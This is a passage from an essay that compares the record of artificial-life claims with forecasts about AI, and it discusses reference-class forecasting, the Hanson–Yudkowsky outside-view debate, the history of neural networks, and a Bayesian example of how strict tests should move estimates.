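Promises about AI have changed in comparable ways. Around 2010, when very large datasets became available, some enthusiasts predicted an "end of theory", in which computer predictions would replace scientific explanation. *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* reports that more moderate researchers in the social sciences wanted to reform their methods around prediction, and that by the middle of the decade this change seemed close. Methods did change a good deal, but mainly because researchers adopted better techniques for working out causes, which is almost the opposite of giving up explanation.

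Sceptical expectations have fared no better. The same history mentions commentators who have seen signs that AI's abilities would soon plateau ever since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In September 2026, OpenAI published the computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that its agents had found.

Artificial life researchers also misjudged AI, despite their experience of disappointment in their own field. Aguilar and colleagues expected in 2014 that artificial life would replace AI as the most important way of studying the mind by building things, because only artificial life took the body and its surroundings seriously. Gershenson and Čejková wrote in 2021 that artificial general intelligence, or AI that can handle many kinds of task, had so far produced "mere speculations". ChatGPT came out about a year later and was useful in a wide variety of situations.

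Vicsek criticizes forecasts about jobs for treating the technology as the agent of change. The criticism also applies to Farmer and Belin, because they thought artificial life was unavoidable. But it is about how forecasters argue, and a forecast based on a poor argument can still come true.

The main objection to using the sociology of expectations here is that it explains how a promise attracts money and allies, which true promises need as much as false ones. Farmer and Belin's essay, for example, made several forecasts. Those about computing power and programs that write programs came true, but the evolving computer virus has not appeared. The forecasts had the same authors, audience and reasons for exaggeration, so the social setting cannot explain why some came true and others did not. Explaining that requires looking at the content of each claim and how people tested it.

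### The cases compared

The table lists the main claims. "Lasted" means that later work has not overturned the claim or changed it much.

| Claim | Test fixed in advance | Control | Result | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program can be alive (Langton, 1989) | No | None | No agreement | Narrowed |
| Living things will evolve on a large enough board (Conway) | No | None | None | Still pending, with no date |
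| Artificial organisms will appear by 2040–2090 (Farmer and Belin, 1990) | A date, but no agreed criteria | None | Not yet due | Still pending |
| Tierra's evolution is open-ended (Ray, 1991) | No | None | Permanent stasis | Refuted by Ray's own later runs |
| A networked reserve may bring a digital Cambrian explosion (Ray, 1995) | Only for cell types | None | One extra cell type | Left unmentioned |
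| One test can settle whether a system's evolution is unbounded (Bedau, Snyder and Packard, 1998) | Yes | Neutral shadow | A program passed, and researchers wanted more | Redefined |
| Geb's evolutionary activity is unbounded (Channon, 2001 and 2006) | Yes | Neutral shadow, later improved | Passed in most runs | Lasted |
| Complex abilities can evolve by way of simpler useful ones (Lenski and colleagues, 2003) | Yes | Populations rewarded only for the final ability | 23 of 50 against 0 of 50 | Lasted |
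| Large language models gain some abilities suddenly (Wei and colleagues, 2022) | No | Other metrics, from 2023 | Many jumps disappeared, some thresholds remained | Narrowed |
| Self-copiers arise mostly because programs interact (Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, 2024) | No | Runs without mutation, then random search in 2026 | A well-chosen random search was faster | Narrowed |
| Moltbook's agents built a society by themselves (2026) | No | None at first | Several famous posts traced to people | Largely refuted |

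For both claims that lasted, the researchers decided what to measure before they ran the program. Each experiment also had a control that kept most things the same but removed the supposed cause, which was natural selection in Channon's experiment and the rewards for simpler stages in Lenski's. If either control had given the same results as the real runs, that claim would have failed.

Ray had no control for Tierra, so although the variety in the soup was real, nobody could tell how much of it would have appeared by chance. Moltbook's admirers also lacked a comparison. They saw agents apparently founding a religion, but did not know what the site would look like if people had written the posts.

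Wording also affected which claims lasted. Both lasting claims describe a process that people can count or time. The claims about life and society each depend on a word whose meaning people dispute, so a critic can accept every measurement and still reject the conclusion. "Emergent ability" is a borderline case, since researchers could at least rescore the same answers and see which jumps remained.

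Channon also looked for faults in the favourable result and published them. This helped the claim last, because critics found that Channon had already dealt with the obvious weaknesses. Similarly, two of the original researchers took part in the retest of the random-byte experiment. The retest led them to drop part of their conclusion and left the rest much better supported.

A test and a control mainly help people settle quickly whether a claim is true or false. When Bedau, Snyder and Packard applied their test to Echo, the result would have refuted any claim that its evolution was unbounded. Claims without a test and a control can survive for decades because nothing counts against them, as Conway's has.

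A control is not always necessary either. Farmer and Belin's forecast about hardware had no control, and it came true because it extended a measured trend in a clearly defined quantity. The forecast of fifty doublings in the 2000 list is of the same kind.

The lasting claims were also the smaller ones. It is easier to be right about one logic function in Avida than about the future of life, so these claims may have lasted partly because they were small, and not because of how researchers tested them. Eleven cases are far too few to separate the two explanations. Only one large claim in the table had a proper test. This was the claim that a single measurement could settle whether evolution was unbounded, and it ended in redefinition.

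The selection of cases is uneven too. These cases are well known because somebody made a striking claim, and such claims are probably less likely than average to hold up. Aguilar and colleagues list further findings from Avida and related work, on high mutation rates, mass extinctions and ecological networks. Adding a row for each finding would make the record look much better, though none bears on whether a program is alive. The record would look worse if it included the many programs that stalled without anyone writing about them.

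The rows are not independent either. Ray made two of the claims, and Channon's result depended on the test Bedau, Snyder and Packard devised. Several verdicts are open to argument. Someone who accepts Ray's later definition of life could reasonably say that Langton's claim has lasted. The three most recent cases have had only a few years to fail.

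## How far the record should move a forecast about AI

Two of the eleven claims compared in the previous section have lasted. A forecaster could use that fraction as a starting estimate whenever somebody reports emergence in an AI system, then adjust it for the details of the case. Whether this is sensible depends on how well the method works elsewhere and how closely the old cases resemble the new one.

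### How reference-class forecasting works

*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) argues that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. It attributes overoptimistic forecasts to this "inside view", in which people think only about the plan in front of them. People who take the outside view look at how similar plans turned out, as in the earlier example of the late kitchens.

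The psychologist Daniel Kahneman saw the difference in a project that Flyvbjerg (2006) describes in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*. Kahneman's team was writing a new school curriculum in Israel, and each member wrote down how long the work would take. The answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. The team's curriculum expert was then asked how comparable teams had done, and recalled that about 40% had given up and none of the rest had finished in less than seven years. The expert also thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the result. The expert had already known about the other teams but hadn't thought of them when making the first estimate.

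Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, sets out the method in three steps:

1. Choose a class of past projects, broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable.
2. Find out how their results were distributed.
3. Place the new project in that distribution, which usually means moving the planners' best guess towards the average.

Rail projects cost on average 44.7% more than their planners forecast, bridges and tunnels 33.8% more and roads 20.4% more. A cost forecast for a railway budgeted at $1 billion should therefore start at about $1.45 billion. Forecasts had not improved in 70 years. If poor data were the cause, Flyvbjerg argues, the errors would average out near zero and shrink over time. He blames optimism, and also planners who deliberately understate costs to get their projects approved. The outside view avoids both problems because it starts from what finished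 projects cost. In 2004 the British government decided to use the method for large transport projects.

People who announce emergence in a program may also be optimistic or need support, so the method looks suited to their claims. But Flyvbjerg warns that a good reference class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies, and that the outside view may miss unprecedented outcomes. Most of the projects he had in mind were new to their planners but used well-known technology. Forecasts about AI often involve both an unfamiliar technology and an unprecedented outcome.

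### One claim, many classes

The success rate of the eleven claims depends on which claims are included and what counts as success. Two of the eleven lasted, or 18%. Excluding the two claims that are still pending makes it two of nine, or 22%. If the three narrowed claims also count as successes, it is five of nine, or 56%. Of the three claims with a proper test fixed in advance, two lasted, or 67%. Someone announcing a new result with such a test could reasonably cite any of these figures.

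The same difficulty came up with the kitchens. Philosophers call it the reference class problem and usually treat it as an objection to frequentism, the theory that a probability is how often something happens in a class of cases. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek argues that the main rival theories also face versions of it, including the theory that a probability is a person's degree of belief. Someone who believes something to degree 0.2 rather than 0.6 presumably has a reason, and past cases supply reasons for both.

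Hájek's partial solution is to treat every probability as conditional on some description. A claim's chance of lasting is then 18% given that it is among the eleven, and 67% given that it also had a test, and these figures do not conflict. But a forecaster still has to decide which one to act on. A natural rule is to use the narrowest class with enough cases, but the narrowest useful class here contains only three. If one of them had turned out differently, the rate would have been 33% or 100%.

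### The dispute over the outside view

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argued on a shared blog about how suddenly advanced AI might transform the world. The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky later became a book. Hanson's reference class was the handful of times when something had begun to grow at a new and much faster rate:

| What grew | Began | Doubling time |
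|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 550 million BC | 34 million years |
| The population of human hunters | 2 million BC | 230,000 years |
| The population of farmers | 4700 BC | 860 years |
| The industrial economy | About 1730 | 58 years at first, about 15 now |

Hanson extrapolated that the next such change would make the economy double every one or two weeks.

In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, a post from around 2010, Yudkowsky discussed two other classes for the expected leap in AI besides this one. A commenter called taw had put the leap among beliefs in the coming of a new world, which taw said had never come true. Yudkowsky would have compared it with the origin of life and the beginning of human design, after which anyone who had predicted more of the same would have looked absurd. Depending on which of the three classes they used, forecasters would expect nothing to happen,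 the economy to speed up, or the world to change as much as it did when life began. Yudkowsky called the exchange of such comparisons "reference class tennis".

Yudkowsky accepted forecasting from similar past cases for things like homework. In one experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, as they usually did. The next essay resembles the earlier ones as much as they resemble each other, so it can be predicted from them. The invention of farming and the arrival of self-improving AI are not alike in this way. For such events he preferred to reason about causes, even if that gave only vague predictions.

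Hanson replied that he had answered Yudkowsky's arguments for years and had never tried to end the discussion with one extrapolation. He saw the inside and outside views as ends of a continuum, with outside views relying on surface features widely known to be useful, and inside views relying on more theoretical concepts and longer chains of inference. He wanted to know how well those concepts had worked for people who had used them before. Yudkowsky answered that people often search for whichever reference class supports the conclusion they already hold.

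Artificial life illustrates a weakness in both inside and outside views. Langton's inside-view case for living software relied on the concept of organisation, which turned out to have two meanings. With an outside view, people can choose a precedent that fits what they already believe, such as Tierra if they doubt AI or electricity if they believe in it.

The phrase "outside view" then spread beyond its original meaning. In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, lists people using it for extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for bias by feel, and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class, though the others benefited from that method's good reputation. He wanted people to drop the phrase and name the method they were using. A reviewer objected that misuse is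 a poor reason to abandon a helpful distinction, and that it would be enough to ask people what they meant. Kokotajlo called this milder advice very sensible but stood by his own. *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013) had already proposed a smaller change: saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view" and consulting several reference classes.

Kokotajlo reserves "analogy" for comparisons with few cases or loose similarities. By that standard, artificial life's record is an analogy for AI, not a reference class. It can help identify what to check in a new claim, but none of the percentages above deserves much weight as a starting estimate.

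### Artificial life as a precedent for AI

Carlos Gershenson, who had also reviewed progress on the fourteen open problems, is one of the few people to have compared the two fields directly. In *Complexity, Artificial Life, and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he sets them beside research on complex systems and finds similar promises in all three, such as robots smarter than people in every domain and precise predictions of the future. He writes that "all attempts have failed", though he allows in a footnote that new methods might succeed. AI has alternated between periods of high expectations and periods of disappointment.

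Gershenson also thinks the word "emergence" probably caused most of the confusion about complexity research in the 1980s and 1990s, partly because some people used it to mean that a result surprised them. He notes that the word is now causing controversy over language models.

His explanation for the failures is less convincing than the comparison. As in 2021, he points to the limits of formal systems. This time he cites the theorems of Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing, which show that no consistent formal system can prove every truth of arithmetic and that no procedure can decide every mathematical question. People cannot decide every mathematical question either, so the theorems do not show that a program must remain worse than a person. He also gave self-driving cars as an example, complaining in July 2024 that they were still "two years away" after more than fifteen years, but Waymo was by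 then carrying paying passengers without a driver in Phoenix and San Francisco.

There are three main reasons to treat artificial life as a precedent for AI. First, the two fields share a vocabulary, so researchers who describe language models as emergent, open-ended or alive inherit the ambiguities of those words. Second, both fields have relied on striking demonstrations, which show a system at its best, as Tierra's first night did. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson says that people in every AI boom since the 1930s pointed mainly to demonstrations of things no machine had done before. Third, people in both fields have often decided what counts as success after seeing the result.

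There are also reasons not to let the record move a forecast about AI. Many claims about AI concern performance on tests with right answers, and a model can score badly on those. AI also has users in MacKenzie's sense, who soon find out when a model fails. And AI has improved as computing power has grown, whereas Ray did not expect a bigger version of the original Tierra to escape stasis.

Most of these arguments do not conflict, because they concern different claims. Google can count the lines of code that AI writes, and Tierra's stasis has no bearing on that number. No such count shows whether the agents on Moltbook formed a society, and the artificial life cases are a close match for that claim. The kind of claim is therefore a better guide to choosing precedents than the field it comes from.

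### Neural networks as a rival precedent

In July 1958 The New York Times reported that the US Navy expected the perceptron, an early neural network designed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, to eventually walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious. Each of its units gave every input its own weight, added up the weighted inputs, and switched on if the total passed a threshold. The machine adjusted the weights when it made a mistake.

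In 1969 the computer scientists Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published proofs of what the simplest such networks cannot do. The smallest example is recognising when exactly one of two inputs is on. Call the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold t. A single unit would have to meet four conditions:

- With both inputs off, it stays off, so 0 ≤ t.
- With only the first on, it switches on, so w₁ > t.
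- With only the second on, it switches on, so w₂ > t.
- With both on, it stays off, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ t.

The second and third conditions together require w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Because t is not negative, 2t is at least as large as t, so w₁ + w₂ > t, which contradicts the fourth condition. No amount of training can therefore find weights that work. But a network with another layer does the task easily. One unit detects that at least one input is on, another detects that both are, and a final unit switches on when the first unit is on and the second is off.

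Most researchers and funders moved from neural networks to other approaches in the 1970s. A practical way of training networks with several layers became widely known in 1986, and computers gradually became fast enough to use it on large problems. In a 2012 photo-labelling contest, a network from the University of Toronto got about 15% wrong, against 26% for the runner-up. Today's language models are also neural networks.

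Neural networks can now see, talk, write and control walking robots, so the abilities promised in 1958 have largely arrived, though they took half a century. Reproduction has not gone beyond small experiments like Hintze's, and there is no agreement about consciousness. Farmer and Belin's forecast fared similarly, since its predictions about what programs would do came true but the question of whether they were alive stayed open.

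Neural networks were neglected in the 1970s but later worked well, so their neglect was no proof that they could never work. Minsky and Papert's theorems about their limits were correct but covered only networks of a particular kind. Similarly, Tierra's stasis is strong evidence against Tierra's design but much weaker evidence against evolution in computers generally.

The comparison does not show that abandoned promises usually come true. Neural networks are famous because they succeeded, and nobody keeps a list of the ideas that researchers dropped in 1970 and never took up again. Having an easily recognised measure of success also helped neural networks. The judges in 2012 only had to count mislabelled photographs, while researchers on open-ended evolution have not agreed on a comparable measure.

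### A worked example

Suppose that one in ten claims of a certain kind is true. This figure and the others in the example are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. The chance that a claim is true, once some evidence has appeared, is

(p × a) ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

where p is the starting chance, a is the share of true claims that produce such evidence, and b is the share of false claims that do. With 1,000 claims, of which 100 are true, the results are these:

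| Evidence | True claims with it | False claims with it | Chance that such a claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasm, which half of all claims attract | 50 of 100 | 450 of 900 | 10% |
| Passing a strict test | 80 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 47% |
| Passing a loose test | 80 of 100 | 540 of 900 | 13% |

Enthusiasm doesn't change the estimate, because true and false claims attract it equally often. If true claims attracted somewhat more, it would count for a little. The two tests pass true claims equally often, but 60% of false claims also pass the loose test, compared with 10% for the strict one, so passing the loose test is nearly worthless as evidence. A forecaster should therefore ask how a false claim might have passed a test before taking any comfort from the result. The record of artificial life is most useful here, because it shows several ways this can happen. A run may end before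 the system stops producing novelty, a picture may look like a cell without behaving like one, or people may have written what the agents appeared to say.

Failures are also informative. A claim that fails the strict test has a 2.4% chance of being true, compared with about 5% for a claim that fails the loose test.

People who choose different reference classes will start from different figures, but strict tests bring them closer together:

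| Starting chance | After one strict test | After two |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 77% |
| 10% | 47% | 88% |
| 20% | 67% | 94% |

The last column assumes that the tests are independent. If a model had seen the answers to both tests during training, passing the second would add almost no evidence beyond passing the first. If the tests are independent, two forecasters whose starting estimates differ fourfold can both end up fairly confident after the model passes both. The choice of reference class therefore matters most when there is little direct evidence.

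### Three kinds of claim

A claim about a measured ability, such as solving a certain type of mathematical problem, is the easiest to test strictly. An examiner can write new problems, keep them from the developers and set the pass mark before testing the model. Few models without the ability would pass, so one result can outweigh all the evidence from Tierra. The main danger is that the test becomes easier to pass without the ability and nobody notices, for example because its questions leak into the training data. The dispute over metrics matters less here, because changing the metric cannot give a model an ability it lacks.

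A mechanism is harder to establish, because several mechanisms can produce the same performance. In the naming game, for example, both rival explanations predict that the models will agree on a letter, so agreement is a weak test of either. A stricter test removes the supposed cause and leaves everything else unchanged. Lenski's team did this when they stopped rewarding the simpler functions in Avida, and Google's researchers did it when they searched for self-copiers without letting programs interact.

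The artificial life record deserves more weight in judging claims about mechanisms than claims about abilities. The self-copying programs did copy themselves, and only the explanation needed correcting. Somebody who hears that an AI system has an impressive ability because of some new internal process could sensibly accept the ability and wait for a control experiment before accepting the explanation.

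Claims about life or endless novelty form a separate group. Without an agreed definition of life, the shares a and b have no definite values, and a forecast of "70% likely to be alive" mixes a guess about the program with a guess about how people will use the word "alive". Stating a definition, as Hintze did, helps a good deal.

Endless novelty has a clear enough meaning, but no finite run can confirm it. A researcher can still test a more limited claim strictly by naming the period and the control in advance, or by using Ackley's check that more memory raises the ceiling. The record should make a forecaster most cautious about claims of endless novelty, particularly when they rest on a short run.

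### Sceptical forecasts that events overtook

Caution can also go too far. Between June and October 2022, 169 people took part in a forecasting tournament on long-term risks to humanity. They included subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate predictions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 38 of the questions had been resolved by mid-2025, and the two groups did about equally well overall. Both underestimated AI, as the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports:

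| What AI achieved | Chance given by superforecasters | Chance given by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, the exam on 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |

In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a result to which the superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance. This result and the three in the table were far from independent, because faster progress in language models raised every score. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have put the chance of all four together at about 1 in 32,000, but it is fairer to count them as one large mistake about the speed of progress than as four separate ones. The mistake was about measured abilities, and a history of inflated promises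 is a worse guide to claims of that kind than to any other.

Hanson made the sceptical case earlier and more explicitly in *This AI boom will also bust*, an essay from late 2016. He compared deep learning to a plumbing improvement that works only on the largest pipes. Such an improvement allows dramatic demonstrations, but most pipes are small, and most companies need only simple statistics on clean data. He concluded that deep learning could not remake the world economy in two decades and that the boom "must soon bust".

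Ten years later the boom has grown much larger, so the second part of that forecast was wrong. The first part runs until about 2036. Hanson was also arguing against a 2013 estimate by Frey and Osborne that 47% of American jobs were at risk from computers, perhaps within a decade or two. Nothing close to that share has disappeared. But Hanson also said that if he were wrong, he would expect to see an "awe-inspiring rate of success" across a wide range of uses. That has happened in programming, at least, where AI was generating three-quarters of Google's new code by April 2026.

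In the 2019 interview, Hanson put human-level AI at least a century away. He argued that innovation mostly comes in small steps, that researchers with broad experience did not think they were close, and that from the outside this boom looked like earlier ones. He called AlphaGo's victories at Go impressive but in line with the occasional jumps of the previous 70 years. His forecast has not failed, because its date is still far off, but the argument for it has become much weaker. Unlike earlier booms, this one has produced a single kind of program that can write software, pass exams in dozens of subjects and solve a famous problem in mathematics.

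Hanson had perhaps three or four past booms to compare with, and what followed fell outside their range. Flyvbjerg had pointed out this weakness in the method. A sceptical starting estimate does limited harm if the forecaster keeps revising it. A forecaster who starts at 2.3% should move to about 16% after a claim passes one strict test like the one in the example, and to about 60% after it passes a second, independent one.
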